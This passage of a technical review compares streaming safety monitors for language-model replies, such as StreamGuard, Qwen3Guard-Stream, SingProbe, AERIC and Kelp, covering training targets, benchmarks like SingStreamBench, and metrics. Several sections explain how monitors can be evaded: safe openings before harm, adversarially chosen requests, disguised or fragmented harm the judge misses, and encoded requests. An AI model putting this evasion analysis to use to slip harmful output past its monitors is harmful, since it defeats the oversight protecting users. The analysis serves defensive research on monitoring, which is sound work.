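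Results on ordinary test sets are closer than the timing test suggests. Over six collections of safe and unsafe replies, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 80.4. About half of that difference comes from one collection, SafeRLHF, where the scores were 69.2 and 64.6. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored higher on HarmBench, 85.0 to 83.3, and also led there at the smaller sizes. Kavumba and colleagues also compared their 3-billion-parameter version with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The averages tied at 81.0, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had the lower false positive rate on XSTest.

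The judge probably accounts for part of this pattern. StreamGuard learned from the verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads finished replies and averages 83.6 on the same six collections in strict mode. StreamGuard matches it on BeaverTails and scores lower on the other five, which is about what one would expect given that training, and respectable for a monitor that has to judge replies before they are finished. Qwen3Guard-Gen also judged the rollouts behind Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels, so both monitors probably inherit many of the same blind spots.

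Kavumba and colleagues also trained Gemma and Qwen models on the targets they had computed for Llama 3. The three models split text into tokens differently, so a target for token 40 in one may have no exact counterpart in another. Attaching each target to the text of its prefix solves this problem. The researchers present this as an advantage over boundary labels, which give a token's position, but a developer could just as easily convert a boundary to a position in the text.

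The timing test contains no safe replies, so even a small monitor that flags text too readily can do well on it. The smallest of these transferred models, a Gemma version with 0.3 billion parameters, averaged only 75.3 on the ordinary test sets and flagged 11.6% of the safe XSTest replies. Its F1 on the timing test was still 97.6, slightly above the 97.5 of the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Few of the test replies turn harmful late

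The replies that matter for back-loaded harm are those with at least one safe sentence before the unsafe one, and they make up only 9% of the test, or about 73 replies. StreamGuard was late on or missed 7.4% of all replies, about 60. From the published average alone, the share of later-onset replies it stopped on time could be anywhere from about 18%, if all the failures were among those 73, to 100%, if none were.

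Even a perfect score on those 73 replies would be ambiguous, because an alarm at the first word counts as on time however late the harm arrives. A monitor that stopped every reply after two tokens would score 100%. The XSTest results show that StreamGuard does not do this to safe replies, but not whether it stops an unsafe reply with a safe opening because harm is near or because the request looked harmful from the start. StreamGuard reads the request and can also classify requests, with an average F1 of 88.2 on seven test sets, so it could score well on these replies by judging the request alone.

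Boundary detectors also get credit for early alarms, and some evidence suggests they raise them. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM both tended to stop much earlier than the marked token, which the paper attributes to overfitting on keywords. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream reacted late, but at thresholds that flagged few safe replies. A monitor's timing depends on its threshold as well as what it learned to detect.

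The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allows a rough check on this. Its figure of nearly 86% counts only first flags inside the marked sentence, while the on-time rate of 89.9% also includes earlier ones. If both figures describe the same version of the monitor, it flagged about 4% of the replies before the unsafe sentence. Only 9% of the replies had an earlier sentence, so the boundary detector would have flagged nearly half of those early.

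The test also leaves out difficult cases, because the Qwen team removed replies on which its annotators disagreed about the first unsafe sentence. Annotators are most likely to disagree when harm builds up gradually. The team's 569 replies with reasoning traces would have been a harder test of delayed harm, but Kavumba and colleagues give no results for them. Their appendices break down results on the ordinary test sets, transfer between model families and time per decision, but include no test that puts a long safe opening before the harm. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a benchmark that Ant Group built for that purpose, but gives no score for StreamGuard.

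### The forecast depends on who continues the text

The risk of a prefix depends entirely on how it is continued. Changing the models that write the rollouts, or the way their scores become a target, therefore changes the forecast the monitor learns. Kavumba and colleagues tried several variants with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| How the targets were made | On time | Late | Missed | Safe XSTest replies flagged |
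|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, four models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Mean, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Swapping the small model that generated the rollouts for another changed the on-time rate by 7.9 points, nearly three times the difference between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream at this size. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 alone, StreamGuard was on time less often than Qwen3Guard-Stream. Qwen2.5 probably returned to safe text more often when it continued a doubtful prefix, which would have lowered the targets and delayed the alarms. Llama 3 rollouts would have had the opposite effect. Each set of forecasts may still correctly describe what its own rollout model tends to write.

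This is awkward for a company whose chatbot is neither of these. The company could generate the rollouts with its own model, but would have to repeat the work whenever that model changed. A mixture of models is a compromise, and Kavumba and colleagues chose theirs because it better balanced early stops against false alarms. It reflects the average behavior of four models, which may not match that of another model.

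The last two rows of the table effectively change the threshold. Suppose the judge scores each rollout 0 or 1, and the rollouts are independent. The highest of 16 scores is then 1 with probability 1 − (1 − R)^16. This exceeds 0.5 once R is above about 4%, so a monitor that learns this target perfectly stops any reply with more than about a 4% risk. The lowest of the 16 scores is 1 with probability R^16, so a monitor that learns that target perfectly doesn't stop a reply until the risk is about 96%.

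Taking the highest score gave the earliest alarms and the fewest misses, but it also flagged 6.8% of the safe XSTest replies, and average F1 on the ordinary test sets fell from 81.9 to 79.0. Most of that drop came from XSTest and WildGuard; F1 on WildGuard fell from 77.8 to 71.2. Taking the lowest score made the monitor slower than Qwen3Guard-Stream. A service that wants earlier alarms could get much the same effect by training on the mean and lowering the threshold, which it could later adjust without retraining.

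### When a correct forecast stays silent

Suppose 2% of the replies with a certain opening end in harm. A calibrated monitor, one whose forecasts match the actual frequencies, correctly gives the opening a score of 0.02. In 10,000 such replies, it doesn't flag the 200 that will turn harmful. To stop those 200 during the opening, the service would have to lower its threshold to 0.02 and stop the other 9,800 as well. Better training can't fix this if the opening looks the same in harmful and harmless replies. The more aggressive targets wouldn't help much either. With the highest of 16 scores, a risk of 2% becomes a target of 0.28, still below 0.5.

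Whether such a low threshold makes sense depends on how bad each kind of error is. If *H* is the harm from letting a harmful reply through and *F* is the harm from cutting off a safe one, a service should stop the reply when R · H exceeds (1 − R) · F, or equivalently when R exceeds F / (F + H). The default threshold of 0.5 is appropriate if the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 0.02 is reasonable only if letting a harmful reply through is 49 times as bad as a mistaken stop. That ratio is easy to believe for weapon instructions but far too high for film spoilers. But stopping every reply with this opening would have much the same effect as refusing the request.

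StreamGuard's forecast of harm should rise as the opening ends. In the earlier example, the 200 words about the cast and the scenery give little sign of a spoiler, but "In the last scene the gardener" strongly suggests one. StreamGuard could stop there, a few words before the confession. If the service shows text as it arrives, this would keep the spoiler from the user, whereas a boundary detector that waits for "confesses" would stop too late. With a clause buffer, both would stop the spoiler before the user sees any of it.

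A calibrated forecast is right only on average, so it can also be far too low for requests that an adversary has chosen. Suppose 10,000 requests look alike to the monitor, and 50 of them come from people who have worked out how to get harm after a safe opening and always succeed. If 1% of the other 9,950 end in harm by accident, about 150 of the 10,000 replies turn harmful, and the calibrated forecast is 0.015. The true risk for the 50 deliberate attempts is 1. An adversary therefore has a strong reason to write requests that look to the monitor like ones that rarely lead to harm.

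An adversary can change how a model continues a reply as well as what it is asked. StreamGuard's targets reflect how four publicly available models finish a reply when the only interference is the wording of the training requests. After a given prefix, those models might turn to a refusal while a chatbot manipulated into dropping its usual caution goes on to give the instructions. A target based on the four models' rollouts would then be too low. A boundary detector has an easier task in this respect, because whether the existing text is already unsafe does not depend on what the model would write next, though the detector can still misjudge unfamiliar text.

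Disguised output causes a different kind of error, since the forecast is really a forecast of the judge's verdict. If the judge recognises a share *s* of harmful endings and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then the average target for a prefix with true risk R is:

target = s · R + f · (1 − R)

If a judge recognises a third of disguised harm and never flags safe text, a prefix with a true risk of 0.9 gets a target of 0.3. If StreamGuard learns to predict that target exactly, it lets the reply continue. Even a prefix certain to lead to disguised harm gets a target of only 0.33. More rollouts reduce the random error in the target, but they don't correct the underestimate caused by the judge.

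In theory, taking the highest score could fix this. If each of 16 rollouts has an independent 30% chance of being judged harmful, the chance that at least one is judged harmful is 99.7%. Real verdicts are not independent, because a judge that misses a particular disguise in one rollout will tend to miss it in all 16. Taking the highest score also magnifies the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe endings, a completely safe prefix gets an average target of 0.56 and the monitor stops the reply.

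Harm that the judge misses affects boundary labels more than forecast targets. If the judge recognises only a third of the harm, the share of rollouts it marks as bad will rarely reach Qwen3Guard-Stream's 85% cut-off, so the method will usually find no boundary for the monitor to learn. A forecast target of 0.3 at least preserves a weak signal. A service could act on it by lowering the threshold to 0.25, but it would then also stop replies whose true risk is 0.3, seven in ten of which would have ended harmlessly.

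## Testing monitors on safe openings followed by harm: SingStreamBench

In the test of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, only about 73 of the 813 replies have even one safe sentence before the harm. Ant Group's security laboratory built SingStreamBench to provide replies with longer safe openings, including some replies that turn unsafe and others that stay safe to the end. Qwen3Guard-Stream does noticeably worse on it than on FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built to train SCM. SingStreamBench is less useful for testing how well monitors forecast harm, because its main measure can count a correct early warning as an error.

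### Where harm begins in older datasets

FineHarm already labels individual words, so in principle it could show whether a monitor reacts at the right moment. The *SingProbe Technical Report* says that Ant Group's researchers inspected these labels by hand and found substantial noise, but it gives no error rate. Some of the noise comes from FineHarm's labelling rule. In the sentence "The gardener confesses to the murder in the last scene", the rule would mark "gardener", "confesses", "murder", "last" and "scene" as harmful and the other five words as harmless. A monitor that correctly treated the whole sentence as a spoiler would be scored as wrong on half of its words.

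Ant Group also objects to labelling single words at all, because harm usually comes from how words combine. For example, a review can contain both "gardener" and "murder" without spoiling the plot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss nuances of meaning and context.

The other problem is that most unsafe replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. In 91% of the 813 replies that Kavumba and colleagues used, the first sentence was unsafe. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a monitor that reads a model's internal signals, includes a count that seems to contradict this. When a language model, Kimi-K2, looked for the first harmful word in each reply, it found that word among the first ten positions in only 1.25% of the replies.

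Both figures can be right, because sentences in FineHarm's harmful replies average about 20 words, so ten words cover only about half a sentence. Kavumba and colleagues also note that unsafe sentences typically begin with neutral wording. For example, in "The film is set in Norway, and the murderer turns out to be the gardener", the spoiler is the fifteenth word. The *Kelp* count would put this reply in its next group, positions 10 to 49 (counting from zero), although the spoiler is in the first sentence.

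The replies also come from different sources. Kelp's training data consist of replies by newer models with safety training, which may be more likely to begin with a disclaimer. In one published example, Qwen3-8B first explains that the exercise is hypothetical and defensive, then drifts towards technical steps. Some of the harm after the tenth word therefore probably follows an opening like this, but we can't tell how much from the 1.25% figure. Li, Wu and colleagues use the figure only to justify training their monitor to treat the first ten tokens of every reply as safe, and it does support that.

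### Six kinds of test case

SingStreamBench has six tiers, which vary the request, the reply or both. The last column of the table shows what each tier would look like on the film site, where revealing an ending counts as harm.

| Tier | Request | Reply | Film-site version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | The user asks who did it, and the chatbot says so at once |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | The user asks who did it, and the chatbot declines to say |
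| 2 | Original | Safe opening, safe continuation | The chatbot describes the plot but stops short of the ending |
| 3 | Original | Added background or disclaimer, then the unsafe reply | The chatbot describes the director's career, then names the murderer |
| 4 | Background text, then the original request | Original unsafe reply | The user describes the film at length before asking, and the chatbot names the murderer |
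| 5 | One unsafe question with one to three safe ones | Safe answers, then the unsafe one | The user asks about the cast, the music and the murderer, and the chatbot answers in that order |

The researchers built these cases in four steps:

1. They sampled requests and replies from public safety datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuard and XSTest. Three language models checked each reply's label, and only pairs that all three accepted went into the benchmark.
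2. They had one of the three models, chosen at random each time, write the refusals, the added openings and the background text. They also combined unsafe questions with safe ones.
3. They split each reply into sentences and had one model, Kimi-K2.6, judge the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The onset is the start of the sentence that first makes the prefix unsafe.
4. They took examples with a safe opening and had a model continue from the same request and opening without any harm.

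The full set has 2,428 samples. People checked 210 samples by hand, and these form the core set.

The refusals test whether a monitor reacts to the request instead of judging the reply. The request is unsafe but the reply is not, so an alarm must come from the request or from words the refusal repeats. The safe continuations test whether the opening itself sets off the monitor. When a safe continuation and an unsafe reply share the same request and opening, an alarm during the opening stops both.

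The safe-then-unsafe replies test whether a monitor can still recognise harm after harmless text. The unsafe part is the original reply, so if a monitor catches that reply when it appears alone but misses it after a disclaimer, the disclaimer is the likely cause. A useful monitor also has to let the refusals and safe continuations through, since one that flagged everything would catch all the safe-then-unsafe replies.

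Some of these choices probably make the test easier than real traffic. Requiring three models to agree removes doubtful cases. The original replies were also written to stand alone, so they may visibly start afresh after the added disclaimer, giving monitors a cue they would not get from a reply that drifts into harm.

The onset labels are also a little early. If the unsafe sentence is "In the last scene the gardener confesses to the murder", every word from "In" onwards counts as unsafe, although the spoiler only starts at "confesses". This slightly favours monitors that flag the sentence before the confession appears over those that flag it only afterwards.

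### Qwen3Guard-Stream after a long opening

The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode.

| Test set | Reply-level AUC | Token-level AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | 0.9933 | 0.9549 |
| SingStreamBench, core set | 0.9616 | 0.8684 |
| SingStreamBench, full set | 0.9370 | 0.8447 |

The monitor ranks an unsafe token and a safe one in the wrong order about 4.5% of the time on FineHarm, 13% on the core set and almost 16% on the full set. A larger monitor would not necessarily help, since the smaller 4-billion-parameter version scored higher on both the core set (0.8896) and the full set (0.8528).

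Timing explains only part of this drop. Reply-level AUC, which ignores when in a reply the alarm comes, fell too, so the monitor also had more trouble telling harmful replies from safe ones. It may have missed harm after a long opening, raised false alarms on refusals and safe continuations, or both. The published scores pool all six tiers, so we can't tell which from them. FineHarm and SingStreamBench also define unsafe text differently, which may account for some of the drop in token-level AUC.

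### Four ways to train the same probe

The laboratory's own monitor, SingProbe, is a small classifier (a probe) that reads a model's internal activations. The main version has about 5 million parameters and reads activations from three layers of Ling-3.0-flash, a language model with 124 billion parameters. The model already computes these activations as it writes, so the probe adds less than 0.5% to the time per token.

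Each token in the training data inherits its reply's label, and SingProbe's training method compensates by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe already considers risky. If *p* is the probe's current score for a token, the weight of that token is:

weight = exp(β · p / T) / (sum of exp(β · p / T) over all tokens in the reply)

The loss for a reply is the weighted average of its token losses. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the spread of the probe's scores across a training batch. Early in training, when the scores are similar and mostly meaningless, β is close to 0 and every token gets nearly the same weight. This is meant to stop a few accidental high scores from dominating the loss.

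In an invented example with β = 1 and T = 0.2, two four-token replies share their first three tokens, and only one ends in harm.

| Reply | Score of each opening token | Score of last token | Weight of each opening token | Weight of last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7% | 94.8% |
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% | 25% |

Training on the unsafe reply barely raises the opening's scores, because almost all the weight is on the reply's last token. Training on the safe reply lowers them, with about 14 times as much weight. If the two replies are equally common and the weights stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the opening scores about 0.06. With equal weights it would be lowest at 0.5, the true risk, so confidence weighting makes the monitor less of a forecaster and more of a boundary detector. The weighting also suppresses false alarms, because a stray high score in a safe reply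 gets most of the weight and training lowers it.

Ant Group compared this method with three others, using the same data, base model and probe architecture for all four. Vanilla gives all tokens equal weight. CC++ reproduces the training objective of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which also favours high-scoring tokens but applies its weights from the start. The third reproduces Kelp.

| Training method | Core set, reply-level AUC | Core set, token-level AUC | Full set, reply-level AUC | Full set, token-level AUC |
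|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.9676 | 0.9175 | 0.9600 | 0.9043 |
| CC++ | 0.9880 | 0.9533 | 0.9790 | 0.9344 |
| Kelp | 0.9936 | 0.9090 | 0.9844 | 0.8981 |
| SingProbe | 0.9922 | 0.9599 | 0.9778 | 0.9294 |

Favouring risky tokens clearly helps on this benchmark. The two methods that do so beat Vanilla's token-level AUC by about three to four points on the core set and about three on the full set. There is much less evidence that SingProbe's cautious start matters. SingProbe leads CC++ on the 210 core samples but trails it on the full set, which is more than ten times as large. Their average token-level AUCs across these two sets and FineHarm differ by 0.0003.

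All four probes also beat Qwen3Guard-Stream on both versions of SingStreamBench, but the comparison is not matched. The size of the base model doesn't explain the gap, since a SingProbe built on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models tested, reached 0.9472 on the core set. Training data may explain some of it, because Ant Group trained its probes on unsafe requests paired with both harmful replies and refusals, and its benchmark includes the same contrast.

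The choice of base model matters about as much as the choice between Vanilla and SingProbe. Across the 29 models for which Ant Group trained a SingProbe, token-level AUC on the core set ranged from 0.9139 to 0.9599 and did not improve steadily with model size.

In all these tests, the base model reads existing replies. In a separate experiment, Ling-3.0-flash and the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny wrote their own replies, and the researchers compared each monitor's verdicts with the majority vote of the other three. SingProbe had the highest average F1 of the four monitors on the larger model (0.65) and the lowest on the smaller one (0.47), although its probes for the two models had scored almost the same on the core set (0.9599 and 0.9529). The F1 scores are rough because unsafe replies were rare and the other monitors' votes can be wrong. They are still a reason not to assume that good ranking on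 prepared text carries over to a live service with a fixed threshold.

### How the measure treats an early warning

Token-level AUC counts every token in a safe opening as safe, so it can penalise a forecasting monitor for a correct early warning. The size of the penalty depends on what the opening reveals about what follows.

Suppose two users ask the film site the same question and get replies with the same 80-token opening. In the last 20 tokens, one reply names the murderer and the other praises the photography. If this opening leads to each kind of ending equally often, the best forecast of a spoiler during the opening is 0.5 for both replies. A threshold of 0.5 or lower stops both, and a higher one stops neither. Reading the model's activations wouldn't help, because they depend only on the request and the text so far, which are the same for both replies.

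A boundary detector scores the shared opening near zero. The benchmark rightly rewards not flagging it, because the user reads only 80 harmless tokens and the monitor can still act once the replies diverge. The forecast of 0.5 doesn't lower token-level AUC either, as long as every harmful token in the test scores higher. If some subtle harm elsewhere scores only 0.4, the opening ranks above it and the AUC falls.

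The measure is less fair when the opening, read together with the request, makes harm certain. A perfect forecaster would then give all 100 tokens of the unsafe reply a score of 1. Add an unrelated safe reply of 100 tokens, all with a score of 0. The test now has 20 unsafe tokens and 180 safe ones. Each unsafe token outranks the 100 tokens of the safe reply but ties with the 80 in the opening, and a tie counts as half:

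token-level AUC = (100 + 0.5 · 80) / 180 = 0.78

A perfect boundary detector scores 1 on the same two replies, but it would have stopped the unsafe reply only at the 81st token, while the forecaster would have stopped it at the first. Both get a reply-level AUC of 1.

High reply-level AUC with low token-level AUC can therefore result from correct early warnings. Kelp shows this pattern, with the best reply-level scores of the four probes and the worst token-level ones. But a monitor can also produce it if its score rises too slowly after the onset, or if it warns early for bad reasons. Ant Group interprets Kelp's results as poor localisation of the harm, but the AUCs alone are not enough to confirm this.

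### Checking forecasts against what follows

A forecast is easier to judge by how often harm follows. Ant Group tested SingProbe this way on 500 safe openings, 350 from unsafe replies and 150 from safe ones. The researchers recorded the probe's score at the end of each opening, then had Ling-3.0-flash continue the opening eight times. Another monitor judged the finished replies.

About 2% of continuations were unsafe among the openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% among those with the highest. SingProbe's scores therefore do predict unsafe continuations, even though its training pushes scores for safe openings towards zero. They are useful for ranking openings by risk, but a service that stopped every reply in the highest-scoring group would stop more safe replies than unsafe ones.

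Only 12% of all continuations were unsafe, although 70% of the openings came from replies that had turned harmful. When Ling-3.0-flash continued an opening, it usually produced safe text. This is further evidence that the risk of an opening depends on which model continues it.

Real openings can come close to the even split in the film example. Ant Group selected 16 openings for which three to five of the eight continuations were unsafe. From each opening, the model wrote 24 different passages of 64 tokens, and the probe scored each passage at its end. The model then continued every passage eight times, and about 76% of the replies were unsafe. Discarding the half of the passages with the highest scores reduced this to 53%, about as low as discarding the half that actually led to the most harm. Once the passages had diverged, the probe could evidently distinguish those likely to lead to more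 harm from the rest. However, some passages may already have contained harm, in which case the probe was partly detecting existing harm rather than predicting it.

SingProbe-Med, a version for a medical chatbot, has one signal that estimates whether a medical error is likely within the next 32 tokens and another that marks the point at which an error can first be confirmed. Two more signals estimate the overall risk and whether the text is about something clinically important. When the system intervened in a harmful reply with a confirmable error, its first intervention came at or before the point where the error could first be confirmed 55% of the time.

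Intervening early means accepting some false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of the replies that needed no intervention, the system's combined score for risk and clinical importance caught 51.7% of the harmful replies. With a 1% limit, it caught 12.0%. These results are for accidental errors, which often follow sound medical advice, and they give a more practical picture of early warning than token-level AUC does.

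### Adaptive adversaries and StreamGuard

The models that wrote the safe openings for SingStreamBench did not see any monitor's scores, so the benchmark tests monitors on typical openings, which may be much easier to handle than the worst ones an adversary could find. It also does not cover disguised or fragmented harm. The harmful text is readable, and the answer to an unsafe question arrives in one piece even when the request contains several questions.

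Ant Group's comparison does not include StreamGuard or any other monitor trained to predict the average outcome of rollouts. The nearest substitute is Vanilla, which also aims to forecast. Its token-level AUC on the core set is about four points below SingProbe's. Early warnings could explain that gap, but Vanilla's reply-level AUC is lower too, so it may simply be less accurate.

Running StreamGuard on the benchmark would help, but its AUC would be hard to interpret for the same reason. A more useful test would fix a threshold, count how many safe continuations StreamGuard cuts off, and measure how much of each unsafe ending the user reads before StreamGuard stops the reply.

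## Predicting harm from a model's internal signals: AERIC, Kelp and ProbGuard

StreamGuard forecasts harm from the text the user sees. SingProbe reads the activations of the model writing that text, and its scores for safe openings predicted how often harm followed, although Ant Group had not trained it to forecast. Other monitors from 2025 and 2026 also use a model's internal signals to try to warn earlier. AERIC and Kelp read activations, while ProbGuard reads the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

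### What the signals add to the text

The request and the text so far fully determine a given model's activations, so a monitor with its own copy of the model could recompute them. The activations reflect how the chatbot interpreted the request and what it tends to write next, but a separate monitor usually has no copy of the model and has to guess both from the text.

Next-token probabilities can also reveal a difference that the text hides. Suppose two chatbots have both written "The murderer turns out to be", with these invented probabilities for the next word:

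| Next word | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 80% | 15% |
| "someone" | 10% | 75% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% |

A monitor that reads only the text would have to give chatbots A and B the same score, even though A is probably about to name the murderer and B is probably about to tease the reader.

These probabilities cover only the next token. When a chatbot is describing scenery 200 words before a spoiler, the spoiler hardly affects whether it writes "fjord" or "mountain". Activations may contain information about later tokens, and *AERIC* (2026) builds on earlier research that recovered upcoming tokens from a single activation. But if a model picks its words partly at random, the ending may not be determined 200 words in advance, in which case there is nothing definite to detect.

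*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a model's activations can reveal harm that a request disguises. The researchers identified one region of activations typical of ordinary instructions and another typical of harmful ones. When they gave a model disguised harmful requests, its activations began near the ordinary region and drifted towards the harmful one as it replied. Of the models tested, Vicuna crossed the alarm threshold almost at once, while Llama 2 took more than 37 tokens on average. The researchers did not mark where harm began in the text, so the drift may partly reflect harm that was already visible there.

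Encoded requests are especially interesting because a model has to work out what they mean before it can answer. Averaged over four models, these requests succeeded 29% of the time with no defence and 14% with TrajGuard. TrajGuard first uses activations to raise an alarm, then has a language model read the text and decide whether to stop. When Liu and colleagues replaced that language model with one trained on similar encoded requests, the success rate fell to about 7%. The second stage runs only after an alarm, so the activations must have triggered an alarm for roughly three-quarters or more of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They also triggered many false alarms. Without the second stage, TrajGuard increased the false positive rate on harmless requests by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system.

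The monitors also differ in what access they need.

| Monitor | What it reads | Use with another model |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC | Activations from one layer | Needs new training |
| Kelp | Activations from a middle layer | Needs new training, though replies from related models can help |
| ProbGuard | The request and the 50 likeliest next tokens at each step, with their probabilities | Can use the same monitor |

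A company that runs its own model has access to all of these signals, but a customer who rents a model through a commercial service usually gets neither the activations nor 50 probabilities per token.

### AERIC: is harm due within 16 tokens?

AERIC compresses each activation to 128 numbers and computes three scores from them, using only 387 trainable parameters. The first score, for future hazard, is the forecast. If *o* is the position of the onset and *t* is the current position, the training label is:

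hazard label = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16, and 0 otherwise

If a film reply has 80 safe tokens and the spoiler begins at token 81, tokens 65 to 81 get a label of 1 and the first 64 get 0. Tokens after the 81st also get 0 under this formula, so the other two scores have to detect harm that has already begun.

StreamGuard estimates whether a reply will ever turn harmful, whereas AERIC's hazard score estimates only whether harm is close. This suits back-loaded harm well because the score can stay low through a long opening and still rise in time. Sixteen tokens' notice is enough to stop the reply before the user reads anything harmful, but only if some sign of the turn appears in those 16 tokens. The onset labels come from FineHarm, and SCM's early stops on that dataset suggest that it may contain few long safe openings to learn from.

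The second score, for support, rises when a reply looks safe, helpful or calming. AERIC subtracts it so that a careful answer to someone in distress is not flagged merely because the subject is grave. The third, the residual score, measures how far the activation has moved in an unsafe direction from a summary of the request. Training uses pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same requests, with a loss that pushes the unsafe reply's score above the safe one's.

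If *f*, *c* and *r* are the hazard, support and residual scores, the monitor combines them and smooths the result:

g = f − α · c + β · r

m = 0.3 · g + 0.7 · (previous m)

AERIC raises an alarm when *m* reaches its threshold. The weights α and β set the influence of the support and residual scores.

The smoothing gives the latest ten tokens 97% of the weight, so a 200-token safe opening can't dilute the score for what follows. But harmful fragments 50 tokens apart don't add up in *m*, so AERIC could connect them only through the activations. Smoothing also shortens the advance notice. If *g* jumps to a higher level, *m* covers half the distance in two tokens and 90% in seven.

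The developers compared AERIC with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on two datasets where harm is often implicit. DiaSafety contains conversations whose safety depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains advice that can sound reasonable. The AUCs below use activations from Qwen3-8B.

| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B) | 0.6830 | 0.8219 |
| AERIC, hazard score only | 0.6839 | 0.6873 |
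| AERIC, hazard and support | 0.6993 | 0.8430 |
| AERIC, all three scores | 0.7143 | 0.8582 |

AERIC's lead is modest. The two monitors' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both datasets, so the difference may or may not be real. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored slightly higher on DiaSafety by another ranking measure, which focuses on how well a monitor finds unsafe replies.

These figures also don't measure early warning, because *AERIC* ranks finished replies by the smoothed score at the last token. The hazard score alone did no better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety and much worse on Harmful Advice, so AERIC's advantage in this test came from adding the support and residual scores. These results don't show how well the hazard score forecasts harm, because its label does not cover harm that has already begun.

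A second experiment measured how soon the monitors stopped replies to openly harmful requests.

| Model writing the replies | Requests | AERIC, within 8 tokens | AERIC, within 64 tokens | Qwen3Guard-Stream, within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 | HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 4 | SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% |

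AERIC stopped far more replies, mostly within the first eight tokens. The experiment made early stops very likely, because the developers had instructed the models to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers. This setup is nearly the opposite of back-loaded harm, and a monitor could do well in it by reacting to the request alone.

The choice of threshold also favours AERIC in this comparison. The developers set AERIC's threshold to catch as many harmful replies as possible while flagging at most 10% of safe ones in a separate calibration set. This 10% "safe-trigger budget" applied only to AERIC. Qwen3Guard-Stream used its own decision rule, which stopped a reply only if it was labelled "unsafe" and let "controversial" content pass. With Qwen3-8B, halving AERIC's budget to 5% reduced the share of harmful calibration replies it caught within 16 tokens from 89.8% to 76.6%. The percentages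 in the table are also shares of all requests, including those the model refused, so a monitor that correctly ignored a refusal would have scored worse.

The result for speed is more convincing. Over 63 requests, with replies of up to 64 tokens, AERIC increased the average time to generate a reply by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The tests used a single graphics processor. A service with a second one could run Qwen3Guard-Stream alongside the chatbot and avoid some of the delay, but would have to pay for the extra hardware.

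### Kelp: a memory of risk and an assumption of a safe opening

Kelp comes from a group at Alibaba, whose members published it in 2026 under the name *PlugGuard*. It keeps a running memory of the reply, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. Before the reply begins, it fills this memory with a summary of the request. At each token, it computes a proposed new memory from the current activation and the parts of the old memory that it judges relevant, then blends the two:

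new memory = (1 − z) · old memory + z · proposal

The gate *z* has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, and Kelp learns when to raise it. A strong sign of harm should raise *z* so that the memory changes quickly, while ambiguous text should leave it low. If *z* stayed at 0.1, the memory would need seven tokens to move halfway towards a constant new proposal, whereas at 0.9 it would move 90% of the way in one token.

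Li, Wu and colleagues also describe an extrapolation step meant to anticipate rising risk. It moves the memory slightly further in the direction of its latest change. During use, this extra movement is 1/2,048 of that change, or about 0.05%, which is far too small to give a useful warning. Any ability Kelp has to predict harm must therefore come from the activations and its training.

The training data have one label per reply and don't mark where harm begins, so Kelp's loss relies on an assumption about how replies develop. It treats the first ten tokens of every reply as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole reply. For the tokens in between, it penalises changes in the score, with an extra penalty when the predicted risk falls.

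The loss doesn't favour any particular time for the alarm. In an unsafe reply of 200 tokens, the score could jump from low to high at token 20 or at token 180, and the loss would be the same. In both cases, the first and last ten tokens have the right scores, and the score changes once and never falls. Kelp has to learn the timing indirectly, from how closely the middle of a reply resembles the endings of harmful replies or the text of safe ones.

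The assumption of a safe opening helps against back-loaded harm. It makes Kelp less likely to raise the alarm because of the request, so a service can let a harmless opening through and keep monitoring. Li, Wu and colleagues tested the memory with and without the loss that encodes this assumption, using replies to requests from WildGuard. Adding the loss raised streaming F1, which counts a reply as flagged if any token triggers the alarm, from 0.51 to 0.83, but hardly changed F1 based on the last token alone. Any reply flagged at its last token also counts as flagged in the stream, so the poor streaming score without the loss must have come from false alarms on earlier tokens.

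Kelp's scores rose as intended for the Qwen3-8B reply that drifts from a disclaimer into technical steps. They were between 0.24 and 0.48 during the disclaimer, rose from 0.53 to 0.80 as the reply turned towards a hypothetical experiment, and stayed above 0.9 once it reached concrete steps. With a threshold of 0.5, Kelp would have let the disclaimer through by a margin of only 0.02 and stopped the reply before the concrete steps.

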